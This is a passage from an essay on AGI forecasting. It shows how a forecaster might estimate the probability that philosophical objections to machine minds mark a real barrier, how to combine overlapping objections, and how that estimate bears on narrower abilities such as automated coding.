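It is better to set q by estimating the steps between the philosophy and a failure than by counting philosophers on each side, because much of their disagreement is about status. For the objection from experience, a forecaster might give 70% to the claim that computers can't have experiences. If they can't, she might give 20% to the claim that some task required for AGI needs experience, and then 50% to the claim that engineers can't find a substitute. Multiplying these invented figures gives a q of 7%, so she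 can think the critics are probably right about machine minds and still expect AGI. But she should not keep adding steps, because multiplying enough cautious guesses will make anything look unlikely.

She may also suspect that the critics understand the subject better than she does. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that they do, and would adopt their q of 90% in that case and use 2% otherwise, her overall q is about 20%. It is hard to say how much she should defer to them. AI researchers may lean towards computationalism, but philosophers who see an obstacle to AGI are also more likely to write books about it than those who see none.

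Considering several objections doesn't necessarily make q much larger. Suppose there are four, each with a 10% chance of identifying a real barrier. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If they are either all right or all wrong, it is 10%, and if no two can both be right, it is 40%.

The objections in this debate overlap a good deal. Dreyfus, Haugeland and the enactivists all argue that nothing matters to a computer, so adding up their probabilities would count that premise repeatedly. Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complexity doesn't use that premise and deserves more separate weight. But they too expect machines to fail in open-ended situations, so a machine that ran a shop well for years would count against all four objections. If each has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right seems nearer 15% or 20%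 than the 34% it would be if they were independent.

### Barriers to AGI and to narrower abilities

If a definition of AGI covers nearly everything people can do, a barrier to any one ability could keep machines from meeting it. For example, machines that could never console the bereaved properly might not qualify as AGI, but this would not affect their ability to write software. Each ability therefore needs its own q, and the q for an ability that AGI includes can't be higher than the q for AGI.

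The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers, which it calls an "Automated Coder". A forecaster might set q at 20% for AGI and 1% for an Automated Coder. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Someone who is certain that no computer will ever be generally intelligent could accept both dates.

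Narrower abilities may matter as much as AGI. Grace and colleagues point out that AI could transform the economy without being general. But some forecasters argue that automated coders will speed up research and so bring AGI soon afterwards. That argument can make F rise faster, but the coders would also have to get past any barrier to AGI, so the forecaster has to apply the full 20% again at that step.
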